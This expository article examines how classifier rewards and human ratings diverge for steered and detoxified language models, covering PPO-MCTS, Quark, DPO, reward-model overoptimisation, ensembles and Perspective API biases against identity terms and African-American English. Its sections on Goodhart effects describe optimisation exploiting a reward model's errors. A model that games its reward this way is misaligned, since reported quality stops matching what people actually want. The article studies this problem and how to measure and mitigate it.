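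Liu, Cohen and colleagues report that PPO-MCTS's tree search raised success on positive steering from 52.4 to 86.7 percent, as measured by the classifier that also supplied the reward. Human raters preferred PPO-MCTS to plain PPO by 49 percent to 27. On negative steering, success rose from 65.3 to 91.1 percent, and raters preferred PPO-MCTS by 47 percent to 29. Its leads of 22 and 18 points among raters are about two-thirds the size of its gains of 34 and 26 points on the classifier.

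The human and classifier results differ more in the individual percentages than in the leads. If raters had judged only success or failure and the classifier's labels were right, PPO-MCTS would have won 41 percent of the positive comparisons and PPO 7 percent, with 52 percent tied. Instead, PPO won 27 percent and only 24 percent were ties. Raters must often have chosen between two texts that the classifier would have labeled the same. If about a third of their answers had been coin flips, a true lead of 34 points would have shrunk to about 22. It would also have shrunk if some of the new successes did not read as positive to people.

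### Toxicity in DExperts and Quark

On toxicity, the raters' preferences look tiny beside the automatic scores. The table shows Quark's results on RealToxicityPrompts. Quark's own toxicity probability is 0.035.

| Quark against | Rival's toxicity probability | Raters: Quark less toxic (%) | Raters: rival less toxic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21 | 7 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 20 | 8 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 12 | 12 |
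| GeDi | 0.217 | 15 | 6 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14 | 10 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 12 | 12 |

Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than all the other systems, but their figures show it tied with PPO and DAPT. The automatic scores for Quark and PPO are also almost equal, but DAPT's toxicity probability is ten times Quark's, which makes that tie puzzling.

Lu and colleagues also tested the systems on WritingPrompts, a collection of fiction prompts not used in training. Raters preferred Quark to all six rivals there, by margins of 5 to 17 points, and chose it over DAPT by 16 percent to 10. Across the twelve comparisons on the two datasets, the raters and the automatic scores therefore never favored opposite systems. The size of the automatic gap predicts the size of the human lead less reliably. The rank correlation between the two is 0.75 on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.66 on WritingPrompts,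 and with only six rivals, neither is statistically significant.

The original DExperts ratings have a similar pattern. DExperts' lead over DAPT was its smallest, although DAPT's toxicity probability was much higher than GeDi's.

### Why 25 samples enlarge the gap

Toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while a rater sees only one from each system. Turning round the first section's formula for equal risks converts a toxicity probability $P$ into the chance $q$ that a single continuation is toxic:

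$$q = 1-(1-P)^{1/25}$$

For DAPT, $P$ is 0.360, and the 25th root of 0.640 is 0.9823, so $q$ is about 1.8 percent.

| System | Toxicity probability | Chance that one continuation is toxic | Toxic texts expected in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 2.9% | 5.8 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 1.8% | 3.5 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.14% | 0.3 |

The gap between DAPT and Quark shrinks from 32.5 points to 1.6 when single texts are compared. In about 98 of 100 random pairs, neither text is toxic by Perspective's standard. A study with 200 pairs would contain three or four toxic texts from DAPT and probably none from Quark.

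A human study of this size could not reliably detect Quark's expected lead of 1.6 points over DAPT. The standard error of the lead in the human ratings is larger than that, at 2.0 points if the percentages count 600 independent answers and 3.5 points if they count 200 majority votes. Raters chose one text over the other in 24 percent of the comparisons between Quark and DAPT, mostly on pairs in which neither text was likely to be toxic, and these choices add noise. With that much noise, researchers would need about 7,000 independent comparisons for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.6-point lead at the 5 percent significance level.

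The improvement is still real, and the 25-sample score understates it in relative terms. GPT-2 is 15 times as likely as Quark to produce at least one toxic text in 25 samples, but 20 times as likely to produce one on a single draw. For a service that generates millions of texts, a fall in the toxic share from 2.9 percent to 0.14 percent would matter a great deal, although someone comparing a few random pairs would hardly notice it. Researchers who want raters to check the worst-case score could show them the continuation with the highest toxicity score from each system's 25, so that far fewer pairs would be harmless on both sides.

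### What the calculation leaves open

Prompts differ in risk, so the true average chances are higher than these estimates. Suppose GPT-2 produced toxic text half the time for one prompt in ten, and the other nine all had the same lower risk. A toxicity probability of 0.520 would then mean an average risk of 7.2 percent instead of 2.9 percent.

Even that is too low to explain Quark's 14-point lead over GPT-2 with raters. Random guessing cannot explain the rest, because guesses would have split evenly and the answers split three to one. As in the DExperts study, raters were probably also responding to milder rudeness, or to offensive content that Perspective misses.

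If they were, the tie with DAPT needs a further explanation. The estimated chance of a toxic text is only slightly higher for GPT-2 (2.9 percent) than for DAPT (1.8 percent), yet Quark led GPT-2 by 14 points and tied with DAPT. The difference between these results is 2.8 standard errors even if each pair counts only once, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DAPT's pretraining on mild documents may be the reason, since it could soften the model's ordinary text without removing the rare toxic outputs that determine the toxicity probability. Raters in the repeat of the DExperts study also preferred DAPT to DExperts, contrary to the automatic scores. Quark's six-point lead over DAPT in the WritingPrompts ratings counts against this explanation, but it is weak evidence in a study of this size.

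Part of the gap in automatic scores may also come from when the texts were scored. Lu and colleagues copied DAPT's score from the 2021 DExperts paper, but scored their own texts with the version of Perspective running between January and May 2022. Pozzobon and colleagues found that later versions give lower scores to the same text. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, dropped from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of publication, although its texts had not changed.

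Rescoring shifted the scores unevenly. DAPT looked less toxic relative to the other older systems than it had at release, which brings its automatic score closer to the raters' view. Pozzobon and colleagues did not rescore Quark, so the size of the gap under a single classifier version is unknown. The human comparison avoids this problem because the same raters read both texts at the same time.

### Testing the PPO-MCTS toxicity result

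PPO-MCTS lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.188 to 0.124, a relative fall of 34 percent. In 200 comparisons, raters called its text less toxic than plain PPO's in 27 percent and more toxic in 19 percent. A sign test can check whether this lead could be chance. It drops the ties and asks how easily a fair coin would produce the remaining split. If one system wins $a$ comparisons and the other wins $b$, the test statistic is approximately

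$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 percent level.

The right values of $a$ and $b$ depend on how the researchers combined the three workers' answers on each pair. The paper does not state this, and Liu, Cohen and colleagues, in *ppo mcts*, the description of their published code, cover only the decoding method. If the percentages are majority votes on 200 pairs, PPO-MCTS won 54 and PPO won 38, so

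$$z = \frac{54-38}{\sqrt{92}} \approx 1.7$$

The two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven is then about 10 percent, and the result is not significant.

If the percentages instead count all 600 answers, as in the DExperts charts, the split is 162 to 114 and $z$ is 2.9. That figure is too high, because three people who read the same pair do not give independent answers. Dividing $z$ by $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$ corrects for this, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' answers on a pair. With $\rho$ at 0.48, the agreement that DeepMind's researchers found for toxicity, $z$ falls to about 2.1. It drops below 1.96 once $\rho$ exceeds 0.59. The human evidence that PPO-MCTS reduces toxicity is suggestive at best. Its advantage on sentiment is statistically significant even if the percentages are majority votes, with a $z$ of 3.6 for positive steering and 2.9 for negative.

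The same test can be applied to Quark's toxicity results, since the paper does not state how the votes were combined either. With 200 majority votes per rival, $z$ is 3.7 against GPT-2, 3.2 against PPLM and 2.8 against GeDi, but 1.2 against DExperts. On RealToxicityPrompts, the ratings firmly support the claim that Quark is less toxic than three of its six rivals.

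## When the reward model also does the grading

Lu and colleagues evaluated Quark with the same models that had supplied its reward, the DistilBERT classifier for sentiment and Perspective for toxicity. They also trained and evaluated their PPO baseline with these models. Liu, Cohen and colleagues did the same for PPO-MCTS and wrote in an appendix that "the reward is the final objective". The classifier influences PPO-MCTS twice, because the value model that guides the search learned to predict the classifier's reward.

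GeDi and DExperts learned from example texts, not from the judge's scores. DAPT is an intermediate case for detoxification, because a classifier selected DAPT's training data but never scored its output during training.

Lu and colleagues trained Quark on 85,000 prompts and tested it on others, so it could not have memorised good answers to the test. It still had an advantage, because it was graded by the same classifier it had trained on. In a hypothetical case, two systems each write text that readers find positive 60 percent of the time. The classifier passes 85 percent of the first system's successes and 10 percent of its failures, so the reported success rate is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 55 percent. The second system trained on the classifier's scores. Good phrasings that the classifier misses earned little reward and became rare, while bad phrasings that it passes became common. If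 the classifier passes 98 percent of this system's successes and 30 percent of its failures, the reported rate is 71 percent, although readers would find the two systems equally positive.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their toxicity models inherit Perspective's biases and limitations, and cite this as a reason for their human study. Raters preferred Quark to DExperts on sentiment, so the overlap between reward model and grader does not fully explain Quark's lead there.

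### Why picking high scores also picks errors

A classifier's score for a text can be split into the quality that readers would see, $Q$, and an error, $E$:

$$S = Q + E$$

If the errors average zero, the mean score is about right for a random sample of texts, but not for texts selected by their scores. The simplest way to select texts this way is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ texts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows five invented continuations.

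| Continuation | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| C | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 3 |

True quality and score both average 5. If a program draws $n$ of the five at random and keeps the highest scorer, the averages over all possible draws are:

| $n$ | Score of the chosen text | Its true quality | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
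| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The score rises at every step. True quality rises more slowly and then falls, because with all five texts available the program always picks B, which has the largest error. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many rounds, since it makes high-scoring texts more probable whether the score came from quality or error.

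Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of a gain in score is real in a simple case. If $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, the real share is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the error variance is half the variance in quality, two thirds of any gain in score is real. In this case, true quality rises less than the score but never falls, however hard the program selects.

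True quality actually falls only if the reward model's errors get worse at extreme scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learned from data in which longer answers were always better. Optimisation then pushes answers to lengths where this no longer holds. They call the steady loss "regressional" and the breakdown at the extremes "extremal" Goodhart effects, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Overoptimisation means raising a reward model's score past the point where true quality stops improving.

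### How true quality changes with distance from the original model

To plot overoptimisation, researchers need a measure of how far a tuned model has moved from the original. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, with $p_\theta$ for the tuned model and $p_0$ for the original, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

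where the sum runs over all possible continuations $y$. This is the average size of the penalty term in PPO's objective, before the weight $\beta$. It is zero when the two models are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. At 3 nats, a text from the tuned model is typically about 20 times as probable under that model as under the original. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged but still shifts the distribution of its output, by an amount that the standard formula gives as

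$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 2.3 nats for the best of 25 texts and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Measuring true quality at many distances would take a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each small model and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

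$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the penalty weight, sets how soon it starts to fall. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\beta$ shrinks as the small reward model grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at 4 nats, roughly the best of 150 texts. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and declines more gently.

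Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so the same KL distance does not mean the same amount of optimisation across methods.

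The gold judge was a model with the same GPT-3 architecture as the models it judged. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may make correlated errors, and that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. If the gold and small models overrate the same texts, the gold curve will keep rising after human ratings have started to fall. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that overoptimisation happens, but it doesn't show how far a sentiment classifier can be trusted.

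One of Quark's detoxification tests illustrates the problem. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the highest-reward fifth of texts, toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the diversity score for two-word sequences dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. This version would rank first on Perspective scores alone, although its output was much more uniform. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the highest-scoring texts.

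### How much optimisation the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the reward model helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of all possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such answers lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$ nats from the original model. A divergence of $K$ nats therefore allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

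The data impose a separate limit. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and the comparisons carry no information about the rest. The gain therefore cannot exceed what perfect knowledge of those $2M$ answers would allow. If $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

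The useful distance from the original model therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as much data allows about 4.6 more nats. Beyond that distance, optimisation can still raise the reward model's score, but true quality no longer improves and may fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the results support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than the exact formula. The gold judge was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences and with training of the language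 model to future work. The formula does not apply directly to the DistilBERT classifier, which learned from labelled sentences instead of comparisons, but the underlying reason still applies, because a fixed set of labels contains limited information about which texts people would find positive.

### Longer training and search in PPO-MCTS

Liu, Cohen and colleagues asked whether their tree search achieves anything that more PPO training would not. They had stopped training after 100 steps to match the performance of Lu and colleagues' PPO model, and now continued with four and nine times more steps. They also tried best-of-n sampling with 50 texts. These are the results for positive steering, according to the classifier that supplied the reward:

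| Method | Success rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.44 | 3.57 |
| PPO, best of 50 chosen by the value model | 51.47 | 3.56 |
| PPO, best of 50 chosen by the reward model | 72.16 | 3.58 |
| PPO, 4 times more steps | 75.50 | 3.87 |
| PPO, 9 times more steps | 86.34 | 4.12 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.72 | 3.42 |
| PPO, 4 times more steps, with search | 96.16 | 3.72 |
| PPO, 9 times more steps, with search | 96.16 | 3.82 |

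Nine times more training almost matches the search's success rate but makes the text less probable under GPT-2 XL. Liu, Cohen and colleagues conclude that search is the better way to get high rewards. On negative steering, the search again has a higher success rate than four times more training (91.09 percent against 83.63 percent) but slightly worse perplexity (3.44 against 3.37).

When the classifier itself picked the best of 50 texts, success rose by 20 points although the language model had not changed, and perplexity hardly moved. Some of that rise must come from picking texts that the classifier misjudged, and perplexity does not show how much. The raters compared PPO-MCTS only with the original PPO model, so it is unknown whether readers would prefer the search to nine times more training, or would notice the improvement from 87 to 96 percent.

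### A sentiment classifier against human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained one GPT-2 model with a classifier that had learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. They trained another with a reward model that had learned from 5,000 choices by paid labellers, who read book excerpts and picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. They used a KL penalty in both cases to keep the text coherent.

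Labellers then compared the two models on 1,024 new excerpts, with three people judging each one. The majority preferred the model trained on human choices in 77 percent of cases. The Amazon classifier would probably have scored the other model higher, since that model was trained directly to raise the classifier's score. An approving product review differs from a happy turn in a story, and optimisation makes such a difference matter more.

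OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) confirms that the labellers who judged the tuned models had also supplied the training choices. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", because a model can learn the labellers' quirks just as it can learn a classifier's. The size of the 77 percent result is therefore uncertain, but it is still good evidence that the Amazon classifier was a poor substitute for those labellers.

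Their summarisation experiment shows how badly results can mislead when the judges also helped to train the system. The labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones in 84 percent of cases for news articles and 96 percent for Reddit posts. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers thought the human summaries captured the message better, and suspected that labellers were saving time by checking for copied text. Using people as judges removes a classifier's errors, but a study also needs judges who did not help to train the system.

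### When the classifier defines the goal

For some questions, it is right to use the same classifier as reward and judge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to know which training algorithm gets the most reward for a given distance from the original model. Their method, DPO, learns from pairs of texts without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, it minimises

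$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move.

In the sentiment experiment, a GPT-2 model continued the openings of film reviews from IMDb. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the more positive one in each training pair was labelled as preferred. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs across several algorithms and settings, evaluated each run every 100 steps, and plotted the average classifier score against KL. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL level, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores.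 *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used the same set-up to compare two newer variants with DPO and found that they achieved higher reward while keeping KL low.

This comparison is sound even if the classifier judges sentiment poorly, because the classifier's score is the goal by definition and $E$ is therefore zero. Rafailov and colleagues could make the plot only because they knew the true reward. They did not know it for summaries and dialogue, so there they used GPT-4 as the judge and checked it against human raters on summaries. Their claim in the abstract that DPO is better than PPO at controlling "sentiment" goes further than the experiment, since no human raters judged the film reviews.

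The same defence applies to some of the steering results. Quark and its PPO baseline were trained on the same reward, so the classifier's scores are a fair measure of which optimised it better. The scores can also be used to compare PPO-MCTS with longer PPO training in this way. They aren't a fair way to compare Quark with DExperts, because only Quark was trained on them, and they can't show that readers would find any system's text more positive.

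### Better classifiers, KL penalties and ensembles

Lu and colleagues expect Quark to improve as toxicity classifiers become more accurate. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) give a reason for caution in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, treated each in turn as the true judge, and optimised a language model against the others. Accuracy on a fixed test set only partly predicted quality according to the true judge, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different quality. Optimisation pushes the language model towards the texts that the reward model overrates most, and these may be so rare in the test set that they barely affect average accuracy.

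A KL penalty limits how far this search can go. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. At a given KL distance, a model trained with the penalty scored higher on the small reward model but not on the gold one, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty made little difference in Quark, where removing it lowered toxicity probability from 0.035 to 0.031 and raised perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3. A penalty can reduce overoptimisation, but it does not measure how much of the remaining gain is real.

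Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used five reward models instead of one. They tried the average of the five scores, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\ldots,R_5)$$

Taking each text's lowest score would help in the five-text example if a second classifier rated A at 7 and B at 5. A's lowest score would be 6 and B's would be 5, so the program would correctly choose A. If the second classifier also overrated B by three points, the program would still choose B.

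Coste and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the training labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With best-of-n sampling, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement between reward models both prevented overoptimisation, and final gold scores were up to about 75 percent higher than with single reward models. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which reduced performance considerably.

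The design of this experiment favours ensembles. All five reward models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. Apart from the random flips, their training labels came from the same gold model that later scored the results, so the labels had no consistent bias relative to those scores. Human labels can have such a bias, and all five models would learn it.

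### Held-out classifiers and shared errors

Another remedy is to steer with one classifier and evaluate with a held-out one, which played no part in the steering. How well this works depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two classifiers' errors. Take the normal case again, with both error variances half as large as the variance in quality. If steering raises the first classifier's score by 3 points, true quality rises by 2 and error supplies the remaining point. The held-out classifier then reports a gain of

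$$2 + \rho$$

The measured gain is the true gain of 2 when the errors are unrelated, but 2.6 when their correlation is 0.6, so more than half of the overestimate remains.

Classifiers trained on the same comments are likely to have correlated errors because they learn from the same mistakes and gaps. If the labellers missed a kind of veiled insult, both classifiers will tend to score it as harmless. If a harmless word appears mostly in abusive comments, both will tend to treat it as a sign of toxicity. A classifier's error therefore has a part that comes from the shared data, with variance $b$, and a part that comes from its own random starting point and design, with variance $u$. If these parts are independent, then

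$$\rho = \frac{b}{b+u}$$

and averaging $k$ such classifiers leaves an error variance of $b + u/k$. More classifiers shrink only the second term. With $b = 0.3$ and $u = 0.2$, the correlation is 0.6, and an average of five classifiers reduces the error variance from 0.5 to 0.34. Even a thousand would leave it above 0.3.

A different model name is therefore weak evidence that the judge is independent of the reward model. A classifier trained on SST-5 would be a poor check on one trained on SST-2, because both sets of labels describe the same sentences. The separate IMDB judge in the PPLM study was a better check, but it was also trained on film reviews and still overrated the tuned GPT-2. A stronger test would use a classifier trained on other kinds of text, with labels from other people. It would first compare that classifier's errors with the reward classifier's errors on steered texts that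 people have rated.

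## What toxicity classifiers get wrong on detoxified text

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* compares Perspective's scores with human ratings of the same texts, before and after detoxification. The raters and Perspective broadly agreed on which methods reduced toxicity most. But after strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as highly toxic looked harmless to the raters.

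### The DeepMind experiment

The researchers started from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters that had learned from C4, a large collection of web pages. They tried three detoxification methods, separately and together:

- **Filtering the training data.** They scored every training document with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22 percent of the documents.
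- **Filtering the output.** The model writes up to four continuations, and the program returns the first one that a separate BERT classifier scores below 0.01. If none qualifies, it returns the one with the lowest score.
- **PPLM**, which shifts the model's hidden state away from toxicity as it writes.

All three together cut toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts. Because the automatic score had so little room left to improve, the researchers turned to human raters.

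The sample of 300 texts per model deliberately over-represented high Perspective scores. It took 35 percent of the texts from scores below 0.25, 35 percent from 0.25 to 0.5, and 15 percent from each of the two higher bands. A quarter of the texts were continuations of toxic prompts. Texts scoring above 0.5 were limited to 30 percent of the sample to protect the annotators, but 62 percent of them still said that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

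When the researchers reweighted the ratings to match each model's normal output, models with lower average Perspective scores nearly always had lower average human toxicity ratings too. For the original model, raters were also more likely to call a text toxic if it had a higher Perspective score.

The agreement between Perspective and human raters did not hold for texts that Perspective scored above 0.75. Perspective's average for these texts stayed at around 0.85 for every model, but the average human toxicity rating fell as detoxification became stronger and, according to DeepMind's summary of *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, ended near zero. This barely affects the overall averages, because detoxified models rarely write texts that score so high.

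The correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings also fell for most methods, though not for all:

| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Filtered data and output filter | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.49 |

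PPLM is the exception, and the paper does not explain why. The figure for all three methods together is hard to interpret because the researchers found only three texts in the top band for that model. A correlation also depends on the spread of scores in the sample, so the human ratings of high-scoring texts are clearer evidence.

### Why fewer toxic texts make flags less reliable

Even a classifier that works exactly as well after detoxification as before will produce a larger share of false alarms. Suppose it flags a share $t$ of toxic texts and a share $f$ of harmless ones, and a share $\pi$ of all texts is toxic. Then

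$$\text{share of flagged texts that are toxic} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With $t$ at 80 percent and $f$ at 2 percent, 10,000 texts would give these results:

| Share of texts that are toxic | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 4% |

Detoxification removes toxic texts, but the classifier keeps flagging harmless ones at the same rate, so it also understates the improvement. Between the first row and the second, real toxicity falls by 90 percent, but the number of flags falls by only 72 percent. Between the second and the third, real toxicity falls by another 90 percent, but flags fall only from 278 to 208. A developer who tries to lower the score further at that point is mostly training the model to avoid harmless texts that the classifier flags.

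The same reasoning applies to the scores themselves. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, cite Jigsaw documentation from 2017 according to which Perspective's scores are normalised on a set of texts that is half toxic. If a score $s$ is the correct probability for such a set, Bayes' rule gives the odds for a set in which a share $\pi$ is toxic:

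$$\text{odds of toxic} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A text with a score of 0.85 would then have a 39 percent chance of being toxic if 10 percent of all texts are toxic, and a 5 percent chance if 1 percent are. DeepMind's result for the highest scores is about what this calculation gives for a model that rarely writes toxic text.

Output filtering probably also makes a high Perspective score more likely to be a mistake than it is on unfiltered text. The BERT classifier removes texts that it labels as toxic, so when a remaining text has a high Perspective score, the two classifiers usually disagree about it.

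### Identity terms, dialect and other false alarms

Many of the false alarms in the DeepMind study mention a minority group. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of all the original model's texts but in 4.1 percent of those with a toxicity score above 0.5. It appeared in 30.2 percent of the high-scoring texts from the model with the most strictly filtered training data. The figure for "muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent. One false alarm, which scored 0.80, recommends a city for a gay and lesbian weekend break.

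One of the researchers read 50 of these flagged texts and judged 34 percent to be toxic, 32 percent false positives and 34 percent unclear. The base-rate effect can explain the jump to 30.2 percent without any change in the classifier, because when a model stops writing open insults, the texts that Perspective flags for their subject make up a larger share of what remains.

Some of the other examples in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* contain a word that would be rude elsewhere, such as an advertisement for a music app called "Idiot B+", which has a toxicity score of 0.81. Others have no obvious trigger, such as a description of a Belgian-style beer (0.90) and an offer of double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95). Perspective was trained on comments from online discussions, which are a different kind of text from advertisements and tasting notes.

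Dialect also raises scores. Among tweets, 27.9 percent of those in African-American English score above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of those in White Aligned English. Different people wrote the two sets of tweets, so some of the gap could reflect their topics. The researchers also used tweets as prompts. After training on the most strictly filtered data, the model's toxicity probability was 0.22 on African-American English prompts and 0.14 on White Aligned English ones. As with the original model, human ratings showed no such gap, averaging 0.02 (standard error 0.03) and 0.04 (standard error 0.04), respectively. With 100 texts per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the human ratings do not support Perspective's ranking of the two.

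Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace these errors to the training labels. Crowd workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in comments labelled toxic, and a classifier learns to associate the names with toxicity. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributes to Perspective's errors because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were.

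### What the errors cost in language modelling

When a classifier's scores guide detoxification, its false alarms make the language model worse at handling harmless text by and about minorities. Researchers measure this with the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each token of a real text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so an increase of 0.17 in loss raises perplexity by 19 percent.

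In the DeepMind study, the strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 on documents with Perspective scores below 0.1 and by 0.90 on those with scores of 0.5 or more. The second increase, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5, is partly intended. But the filtered model also predicted ordinary web text about as poorly as an unfiltered model with less than a third of its parameters.

The loss grew most on text about or by marginalised groups. Before filtering, the model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, it raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than those in White Aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and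 filtering widened the gap.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-2 and other detoxification methods. They used pairs of tweets with the same content in African-American English and White Aligned English, and 1,000 tweets that mentioned a minority identity and that Perspective had not marked as toxic. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White Aligned English and by 4.3 on the identity tweets. With GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White Aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Some of the general rise in perplexity occurs because the detoxification methods were trained on news-site comments and tested on tweets, but this does not explain why the gap between the dialects kept growing as the steering became stronger.

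Xu and colleagues used the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts and had crowd workers compare each detoxified continuation with one from plain GPT-2. The workers found every method less toxic than GPT-2, but they also found the detoxified text less relevant and less fluent after African-American English prompts than after the others. They preferred GeDi for topicality half as often on African-American English prompts as on the others. DeepMind's raters, by contrast, saw hardly any loss of grammar or consistency. They labelled texts one at a time instead of comparing them, and most of their prompts were ordinary web text, so damage to a single dialect would hardly have shown in their ratings.

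A small increase in loss does not prove that a method is fair. Suppose an output filter accepts every text it likes, and accepts a text it dislikes with probability $\varepsilon$. The *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* appendix proves that for a document of $n$ tokens, the filter can raise the loss per token by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

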